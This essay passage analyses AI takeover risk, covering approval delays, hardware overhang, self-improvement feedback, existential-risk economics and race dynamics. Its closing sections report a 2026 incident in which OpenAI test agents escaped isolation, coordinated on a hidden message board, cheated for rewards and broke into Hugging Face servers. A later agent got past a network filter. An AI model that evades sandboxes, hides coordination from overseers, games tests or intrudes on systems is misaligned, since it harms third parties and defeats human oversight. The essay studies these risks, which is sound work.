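The simulation's result about waiting for permission is more useful. Suppose a superintelligent agent could finish a project in 10 days and an ordinary one in 90. If both must also wait 30 days for people to approve certain steps, they need 40 and 120 days, and the advantage falls from 9 times to 3. In Luuk's simulation, required approvals similarly reduced the superintelligent agent's advantage in the digital world from 8.6 times to 2.8. Approvals protect people only if the AI can't get around them, and a hostile AI would try to.

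A real AI could also run many experiments at once. If it needs 20 experiments of five days each and runs them one after another, they will take 100 days. If they fall into four stages of five independent experiments, a large laboratory could finish in 20 days. It could not finish sooner, because each stage depends on the results of the one before. Technological progress would help the AI by providing more automated laboratories and faster instruments, and by leaving fewer basic experiments to do.

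### Could an AI invent nanotechnology quickly?

The dispute over experiments matters most for molecular nanotechnology, which could free an AI from depending on human workers. According to *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an essay by a computational physicist, some people who worry about human extinction believe a hostile AI would choose nanotechnology over nuclear war or a pandemic. Ajeya Cotra expects a vast population of superhuman AIs to develop molecular nanotechnology, or something equally dramatic, within a year or two.

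Denain and Ho (2026) point out in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* that this prediction combines two claims. The first is that AI will become much more capable once it automates AI research, which they find plausible. The second is that enough capable AIs could then build almost any technology within a couple of years. They say almost nobody has examined the second claim by working out how hard particular technologies would be to develop.

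They suggest that researchers sketch a realistic route to a technology and then calculate how long it would take a specified workforce of AIs, such as AIs that match human experts at human speed or work a hundred times faster. If a billion AIs at the level of the best human experts could build nanotechnology within a few years, smarter ones surely could too. The only public example they know of is by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar-power system and found that an economy with plenty of robots could double it on a scale of weeks. Nobody has done the same for nanotechnology, so estimates of one year and of thirty years both rest largely on intuition.

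People who expect quick progress argue that human researchers need many experiments partly because they make many mistakes. An AI that reasoned more reliably could work out more in advance and save experiments for the questions that theory couldn't settle. Computers can already predict the shapes of most proteins, each of which once took months or years of laboratory work to determine.

But the best-known program for doing this, AlphaFold, learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over about half a century. No comparable collection exists for molecular machines. Exact calculations are possible only for very small systems, so chemists use approximations. Without corrections, some common ones handle the weak attractions between nearby molecules badly, and those attractions could make the parts of a tiny machine stick together. A small error in the calculation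 might mean the machine doesn't work at all.

Secrecy would add to the delay. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a post on LessWrong, argues that an AI could not learn most of what it needed by hiding its experiments inside harmless-looking research, because that knowledge would be very specific to nanomachines. That seems right in a society where hardly anybody works on nanomachines. If thousands of laboratories were already building parts for them, one more project would be easy to hide, and the AI would have much less to discover.

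### Computers waiting for better software

A more technologically advanced society gives a new AI more to learn, but also more computers to run on. In *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010), Shulman and Sandberg considered what would happen if computers became powerful enough for human-level AI long before anyone wrote the software. Once someone did, the software could spread immediately to many existing machines. This unused computing power is called a hardware overhang, and it grows as long as hardware keeps improving and the software remains unwritten.

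The total computing power of the world's AI chips has been doubling about every seven months, according to an estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). If that continued for five years, the same software could run on almost 400 times as much computing power. Shortages of electricity and money may well slow the growth before then.

Cheaper computing also lets more people look for the breakthrough. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1*, a post about sudden takeoff, estimates that roughly the amount of computation a human brain does in a lifetime now costs about $200,000 and will cost about $30,000 in five years. A group with $1 million could afford five training runs of that size now and 33 then.

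However, a hardware overhang requires computers that nobody is already using for AI. If other AIs are running on them, a new AI has to take the machines from those AIs or compete with them. To see how much this matters, suppose that a new AI seizes 1 percent of the world's chips and gets one unit of strength from each, while people without AI have a strength of 100,000. The other chips either do nothing to help the defenders or run older AI that defends people and gets a tenth as much strength from each chip. The table gives the new AI's chance of winning in both cases, using the ratio form with m = 1.

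| Chips in the world | Other chips don't help the defenders | Other chips run older AI that defends people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 100 million | 0.91 | 0.09 |

Having ten times as many other chips makes the new AI much more dangerous if those chips don't help the defenders. If they already run the defenders' AI, the increase strengthens both sides and hardly changes the result. The second case is closer to 2026, when companies build data centres specifically for AI and use them heavily. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

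Some overhang would remain if the new software were far more efficient than the old. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* describes an older scenario, advocated especially by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a small team builds a system that becomes superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. Every large data centre could run an enormous number of copies of such a system. In the example above, an AI with the same 1 percent of the chips would have a 0.9 chance of winning if it were 1,000 times as efficient as the older AI, instead of 10 times. Existing AI therefore may not protect people from a vastly better newcomer, although it does protect them from a somewhat better one.

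### AI that speeds up AI research

A new AI could also catch up faster if it kept improving its own software. Bostrom expects an explosive takeoff because of this feedback. Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether the feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating even if AI companies stopped adding researchers and chips.

In their model, the feedback is self-sustaining if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

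- **The return to research** is how fast AI software becomes more efficient compared with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this number at 1.
- **The response of capability to efficiency** is about 6.5, measured on Epoch AI's capability index. Making the software three times as efficient raises a model's score by about 7 points.
- **The response of research to capability** is how much more research a company gets done when its best model gains one point on the index.

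The first two multiply to 6.5, so the last must be above 1 / 6.5, or about 15 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it has been about 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI coding tools gave no clear benefit. In 2026, engineers at Anthropic said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, while 15 percent per point would have required about a ninefold gain.

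The feedback is therefore making research faster but does not yet seem to be self-sustaining. The fourfold gain is the engineers' own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably too high. If so, the feedback is even further from the threshold. But 9 percent is an average for the whole period, and they think the effect is growing, so the latest few points may have been worth more than the first few. They don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

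Even if the feedback became self-sustaining, it might stop quickly. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can be at most twice as fast on that chip. Research also needs experiments, and by one estimate, 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training of its models. Some improvements work well only in very large models, so a society with few chips would gain little from discovering them. A higher level of technology therefore helps the AI, because the same idea is more useful where there are more computers to test and use it.

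Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI might become much better at AI research without becoming much better at anything else. An AI can practise making programs faster millions of times because the results are easy to check, but it can't practise running a port or negotiating with a general that often. It could therefore go through a very fast takeoff in software and still know less than human experts about practical work such as shipping.

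### Long tasks and unfamiliar environments

Tests by METR, the organisation where Cotra works, give some idea of how quickly AI is getting better at mastering new things. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a little over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, though METR later reduced its figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May 2026, METR reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

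That is rapid progress, but a model that succeeds half the time is not yet reliable enough for a long plan. If a plan requires ten such tasks in a row and allows no second attempts, it succeeds about once in a thousand tries.

The ARC-AGI-3 test measures how well AI copes with situations it has not seen before. It places a system in small, game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent in September. With different supporting software, partly designed by OpenAI to help the model manage its memory, Astra scored 99.9 percent.

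An argument that relied on AI being unable to learn unfamiliar things would therefore have looked strong in March and weak by September. But a mistake in one of these games does almost no harm, and the result appears immediately. An AI learning to run a chemical plant might have to wait hours to see the effect of turning a valve, and some mistakes would destroy the plant.

Results on AI research itself are also uneven. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complex debugging. Taking over an unfamiliar factory or power grid is more like debugging, because it mostly involves working out why something has stopped working, whereas optimisation problems usually have a clear score to improve.

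## What society learns about the risk

While AI systems learn about the world, people learn about AI systems. The last of the four arguments is that a more advanced society has had more chances to watch AI go wrong, so it is readier when an AI attempts a takeover. This comparison keeps the hostile AI and everyone's equipment the same, and changes only what people know about the danger and what they do with that knowledge. The argument has three steps:

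1. The society has already seen weaker AI systems fail.
2. It has learned the right lessons from those failures.
3. It acts on those lessons before a much stronger system makes its attempt.

Knowledge of a risk protects a society only if people act on it. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier space shuttle flights and understood the cause. Some of them advised against launching *Challenger* in the cold, but NASA launched anyway.

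### Why early safety work may miss

In an essay for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that safety research suffers from nearsightedness. Nobody knows quite what form human-level AI will take, so work done long beforehand may not help. Someone working on AI safety in 1985 might have studied programs built from hand-written rules, and little of that work would apply to the neural networks of 2026. If takeoff is slow, researchers will have time to examine systems close to the dangerous ones, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord think could make the research several times more valuable.

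They expect a second effect to be larger. In a slow takeoff, worry about AI would spread beyond specialists, and public support for safety work might match or exceed support for work on climate change. Total safety work could then be perhaps hundreds of times what people had done before.

Suppose the work becomes 3 times as useful and there is 200 times as much of it, for a 600-fold increase in useful work. Society would not be 600 times safer, because the easiest problems get solved first and some research has to wait for earlier results. If every tenfold increase in useful work halved an AI's chance of taking over (an invented figure), a 600-fold increase would cut that chance to about a seventh of what it was, which is still a very large benefit.

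Cotton-Barratt and Ord compare a slow takeoff with a fast one, though, rather than a high level of technology with a low one. Their point supports the argument about advanced societies only if those societies have lived with capable AI for some time. If a country had excellent robots and medicine but built its first capable AI last month, it would know little more about AI's failures than a poorer country.

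They conclude that people should generally try to make takeoff slower, but that safety researchers should mostly prepare for a fast one, because few others would have time to help and each piece of early work would count for more. They also warn that publicising the power of self-improving AI might encourage people to build it, so some knowledge about the danger is useful to the people creating it.

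### Richer societies can afford more safety

Economists have a version of this argument that depends more on wealth than on experience. *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020) presents a model in which existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss, rises as a society grows richer and later falls. Pollution sometimes follows the same pattern, which economists call a Kuznets curve. A country puts up with factory smoke while it is poor and needs the factories, then cleans them up once it is rich enough to afford it.

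Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, made the model simpler. The level of technology, A, sets the most that a society can consume. The society consumes a share of this, x, and gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for things such as disease monitoring or by banning dangerous products. The risk of catastrophe in a given year is then:

Risk = c × Aᵅ × xᵝ

Here c is a constant, α measures how strongly the risk rises with technology, and β measures how strongly it rises with the share consumed. The society can therefore reduce the risk by consuming a smaller share.

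In the main illustration, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people keep consuming everything they can, the risk doubles. If they keep their consumption at its old level and put all the growth into safety, x falls to a half and the risk becomes 2 × ¼, or half what it was. This makes everyone safer without making anyone poorer, but it is possible only if β is greater than α. If β is less than α, people can keep the risk from rising only by consuming less and less as technology improves.

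People who can buy safety won't necessarily do so. In the model, they do because extra consumption matters less as they get richer, while the future they could lose becomes more valuable. The risk falls fast enough to leave some chance of surviving indefinitely only if doubling a person's consumption more than halves the value of an extra dollar to that person. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the evidence supports this condition.

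The fall also depends on the more doubtful assumption that somebody sets the best possible safety policy for the whole society. This imaginary planner may care rather little about the distant future, but makes no mistakes and has no rivals.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ran a simulation that begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In the simulation, the risk is about 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall around 2049, and civilisation has about a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely from now on. They chose some of the parameters to make the graph clear, so these figures are not forecasts. Under their formulas, if technology grows at 2 percent a year, the risk eventually falls by only 0.4 percent a year and takes about 170 years to halve. If capable AI arrives within a decade or two, the risk will have had little time to fall.

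*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds that models in which societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth seem consistent with the data. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent only about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of world output. They think this figure greatly understates the real effort because it leaves out the cost of regulations and of work on smaller disasters that also helps against larger ones.

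### When wealth does not buy safety

Aschenbrenner had already written in the original paper that it may be impossible to avoid a catastrophe in the end if larger economies are much more dangerous and research soon becomes less productive.

Critics have focused on the assumption of a perfect planner. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of the paper, one commenter objects that countries spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, and that this fear doesn't disappear when they become rich. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise notes that a lack of coordination could keep the risk from falling. It adds that if developers permanently fix an AI's values before people notice that growth is making the world more dangerous, the AI may underestimate the danger and never take the measures needed to reduce it.

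Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept much of this. They point out that their result is not an argument against regulating dangerous technology, since stricter regulation is one of the main ways their imaginary society becomes safe. They also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments do far too little about existential risk, even by the standards of people who care little about the distant future.

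The model therefore helps explain why a rich society could protect itself, but does less to show that it will. It also covers every kind of existential catastrophe, so the total risk could fall while the chance of a fast AI takeover rose.

### Risks that last and risks of changing

Waiting for society to become wiser has a downside if the waiting is itself dangerous. Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which last as long as some condition does, from step or transition risks, which come from moving to a new condition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, since the longer humanity goes without a way to deflect them, the more likely one is to hit. AI is perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk, because the danger comes from introducing something new, and the total danger does not generally depend on how long the transition takes.

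Trammell and Aschenbrenner work out how faster progress changes the risk in each case. Suppose a society moves through the same series of inventions twice as fast, without changing its safety policy. It spends half as long at each stage, so whether the total risk rises or falls depends on how much more dangerous each year becomes.

| Effect of double speed on the risk per year | Total risk over the same inventions |
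|---|---|
| No change, as with a pure state risk | Half as large |
| Doubles, because each invention brings a fixed risk | The same |
| Quadruples, because haste makes each invention more dangerous | Twice as large |

If people learn to handle AI by using it and correcting their mistakes, AI belongs in the bottom row, because each new system would be more dangerous the less time people had to study the previous one.

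Slowing down is not always safer, however. A society that stopped all progress while facing a state risk of 0.1 percent a year would have a 63 percent chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. Stopping would be perfectly safe if the only risks came from inventing new things. A later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that if any risky technology already exists, the safest rate of progress is usually above zero and could easily be high.

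Their conclusion is about technology in general. In the 2024 version, they explain that speeding up is beneficial when the acceleration is balanced, so that protective technologies arrive sooner along with dangerous ones. Speeding up AI alone could increase the risk even if speeding up everything would reduce it.

### Which technologies should come first

The order in which technologies arrive matters as well as the speed. Bostrom recommends differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He also argues that it might be better for superintelligence to arrive before some other dangerous technologies, because a well-behaved superintelligence could protect people from them.

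Suppose, with invented numbers, that advanced nanotechnology brings a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and superintelligence a 20 percent chance, and that surviving superintelligence removes the danger from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 20 percent. If nanotechnology comes first, people must survive both, so the total risk is 28 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.8). Delaying superintelligence until after nanotechnology would be worthwhile only if the delay reduced the risk from superintelligence to below about 11 percent. That might happen if people used the time to learn how to control AI, but they could also use it to build more machines for an AI to seize.

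Progress in computer hardware could leave society knowing less about AI when it arrives. *Superintelligence 27*, another of the reading-group guides to Bostrom's book, summarises his reasons for thinking that faster hardware is probably bad. AI would arrive sooner, and developers could build it by brute force with less understanding of how it worked. Small projects, which are less likely to be careful, would have a better chance of building it first. Better hardware also gave people the internet, where much of the discussion of AI risk has taken place, but Bostrom suspects that existing hardware is already good enough for that. The guide questions how he could know this, since people in the 1800s probably also thought they had enough machines.

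Bostrom also considers whether brain emulation should come before AI. An emulation would be a computer copy of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person does. Emulations might have human values and behave in ways people understand better than they would an AI's behavior, although humans are often unkind and nobody knows how altered copies would behave. If emulations came first, a later transition to AI might be less explosive, because the new AI would face defenders who were already numerous and fast. But people would then face two dangerous transitions instead of one.

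Work on emulation could also lead to "neuromorphic" AI, which copies some features of the brain without being a copy of anyone. Bostrom thinks this is probably bad. Cotton-Barratt and Ord agree that such an AI would be harder to understand and control, but they suggest that being hard to understand might also prevent it from improving itself quickly. Neuromorphic AI might therefore be the better choice if a slow takeoff is much safer than a fast one. Knowledge of how an AI works can help the AI improve itself as well as help people control it.

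Bostrom's preference for slower hardware assumes that the years before superintelligence are fairly safe. Kenzi Amodei, whose objections the guide reports, doubts this because of the "Great Filter", the obstacle that makes it extremely rare for a civilisation to spread through space. Such an obstacle must exist, because astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of other civilisations. If it is still ahead of humanity, it is probably not a hostile AI, since an AI that spread through space would be as visible as a civilisation that did. Something else, perhaps a technology nobody has thought of, may usually destroy civilisations before they build such an AI. However, the obstacle may have been the origin of life, in which case the absence of visible civilisations is no reason to hurry towards superintelligence.

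### A century of change in ten years

Experience takes time to accumulate, so a society that advances faster gains less experience at each level of technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with a scenario in which all the discoveries and political changes from 1925 to 2025 happen in ten years. About 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier than the one they reached.

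People can't think, argue or hold elections ten times as fast, even if technology advances at that rate. The paper compares this to a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone was awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. If everything accelerated equally, including human thought, history would reach the same outcome sooner.

Official procedures can be as slow as people, even when the matter is plainly important. After Pfizer and BioNTech had the results of their COVID-19 vaccine trial, almost a month passed before American regulators held a key meeting about approving the vaccine for emergency use. One possible reason is a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice.

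Suppose that investigating an AI failure and writing rules to prevent another takes three years. If technology advances at its usual pace, the rules will be three years out of date when they take effect. If it advances ten times as fast, they will be behind by what would normally be 30 years of progress, as though rules written for the computers of 1996 had just come into force in 2026. The society would be more advanced and know more in total, but it would understand its newest machines less well.

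In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 paper, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, regardless of how fast technology advances. If technological growth is slow enough, these measures gradually overtake the danger, and civilisation has a chance of lasting. With faster growth they never catch up, and a catastrophe becomes certain in the long run.

AI advisers could help people understand new developments, and an AI could draft a regulation in minutes, but people would still need time to decide whether to trust the draft. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore recommends improving institutions and planning decisions before the fastest changes begin, so that some of the slow work is already done by then.

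### Companies that know the danger and race anyway

Understanding a risk may not stop anyone from taking it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. A company that spends more on speed is more likely to be the first to build artificial general intelligence, but the AI it builds is more dangerous. When the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk of a catastrophe rises. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects winning to do it more harm than good.

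An example with invented numbers shows how that could be rational. Suppose an AI built in a hurry has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which every company loses 100, and the company that builds it first gains 20 if there is no catastrophe. Building it first is worth 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100, or −16. If a rival builds it first, the other companies face the same risk with no chance of the gain, which is worth −30. Each company would prefer that nobody build the AI, but would rather build it than let a rival do so. Teaching the companies more about the risk doesn't help here, because they already know the exact probability.

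This is a problem for the argument that other AIs would protect people from a hostile one. More companies with capable AI could mean more defenders, but each company might also rush and spend less on safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources and binding commitments can sometimes help. These remedies require someone who can enforce them, however much the companies know.

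### Getting used to AI

Experience can also mislead people about the risk. With each year that AI becomes more capable without causing a disaster, people who worry about it look more foolish. Hardly anybody checks a calculator's answers by hand, and few people would keep checking an AI that had given good advice for ten years.

A record with no takeover attempts is good evidence about systems like those that produced it. If 1,000 similar AI systems each ran for a year and none attempted a takeover, people could be fairly confident that the chance of an attempt was below about 0.3 percent per system per year. But an AI that wanted control and knew it was too weak to succeed would produce the same record. An AI that would want control only after further training might also produce it. The record is much weaker evidence about stronger systems, which are the ones that matter for a takeover.

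When danger increases gradually, there is also no obvious moment to stop and check. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it would not. They knew which event might be catastrophic and when it would happen. If AI improves a little every month, there may be no single release that looks dangerous enough to justify such a check. By the time people become alarmed, hospitals and power companies may depend on the AI and be very reluctant to switch it off.

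A visible failure that does limited damage could counteract this. The nuclear industry has strict safety rules partly because Chernobyl is so well known. In 2026, AI developers had a serious public failure that fell far short of a catastrophe.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and use security flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to leave messages for each other and reach the internet. They broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. The main intrusion began on July 11. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

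By then, Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and was using its own AI models to reconstruct what had happened, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

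The attack was evidence that AI agents could escape from a test, cooperate without permission and break into a real company, but not that they wanted lasting control over anyone. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". The agents were trying to pass a test, and many already had the answer but mistakenly believed they needed more.

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before the attack. The table combines OpenAI's account with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

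| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July security problem did not know how significant this was |
| June 27 | A security alert, which they traced to agents using the message board | Let the test continue |
| July 4 to 8 | The agents' activity had made an internal service fail | Repaired and rebuilt the service, then resumed testing |
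| July 19 to 20 | Another alert, which led them to the Hugging Face attack | Began stopping the tests and investigated more widely |

About seven weeks passed between the first of these observations and the decision to begin stopping the tests. The first step of the argument held, since the weaker failures happened and people noticed them. The problem was the second step, because staff treated the events of early July as a security fault in one service and fixed that fault. The more important fact was that the agents would look for another way out, and they had found one by July 8.

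### What OpenAI learned afterwards

OpenAI's later investigation found that, in one training run, agents had increasingly learned to probe their surroundings when they couldn't complete a task by permitted means, and some had received rewards for solutions they obtained by cheating. The company had therefore been teaching some of the behaviour it was trying to prevent. It also found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board during the attack. Agents that had no way to succeed, and weren't in the habit of giving up, had tried increasingly risky methods.

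These lessons are useful because they suggest specific changes beyond better security for one piece of software. Developers can stop rewarding cheating and give agents an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible.

Outsiders learned less about the weeks before the attack. OpenAI asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour, but only for July 7 to 13, according to Fortune (2026). That period includes the attack but not the warnings of May and June, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of those warnings.

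Some people recognised the danger before the attack. On July 9, two days before the main intrusion, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, was calling for the development of superintelligence to be delayed until 2040.

### What companies and governments did

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the model most responsible, delayed some of its largest training runs, isolated its tests more strictly and used more computing power to monitor its agents' reasoning. It resumed its largest planned training run on August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

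The Press Trust of India reported that on September 20, an agent in another training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. By September 25, OpenAI had said it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press linked the pause instead to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. A few days later, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

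If the September 20 incident caused the broad pause, OpenAI went from warning to pause in five days, compared with seven weeks in the summer. That would be good evidence that a company can learn to act faster. But OpenAI was under much more outside pressure by then. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it in August, and other states had asked it to keep its documents. It is unknown whether OpenAI would respond as quickly once public attention faded. The second escape also shows that two months of improvements had not solved the problem.

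Anthropic had already moved in the other direction. In February, as Semafor reported, it dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, though it continued to study the risks and publish its findings. Its reasoning resembles that of the companies in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, where a company that stops alone gives up the prize without removing the danger.

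An agreement among the competitors could change that calculation. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and that no court can enforce it. Auditors could still help if they told the other companies when one of them was cutting corners, since a company may be more willing to slow down if it can see its rivals doing the same. They would help much less if a company could choose its own auditor and keep the findings private.
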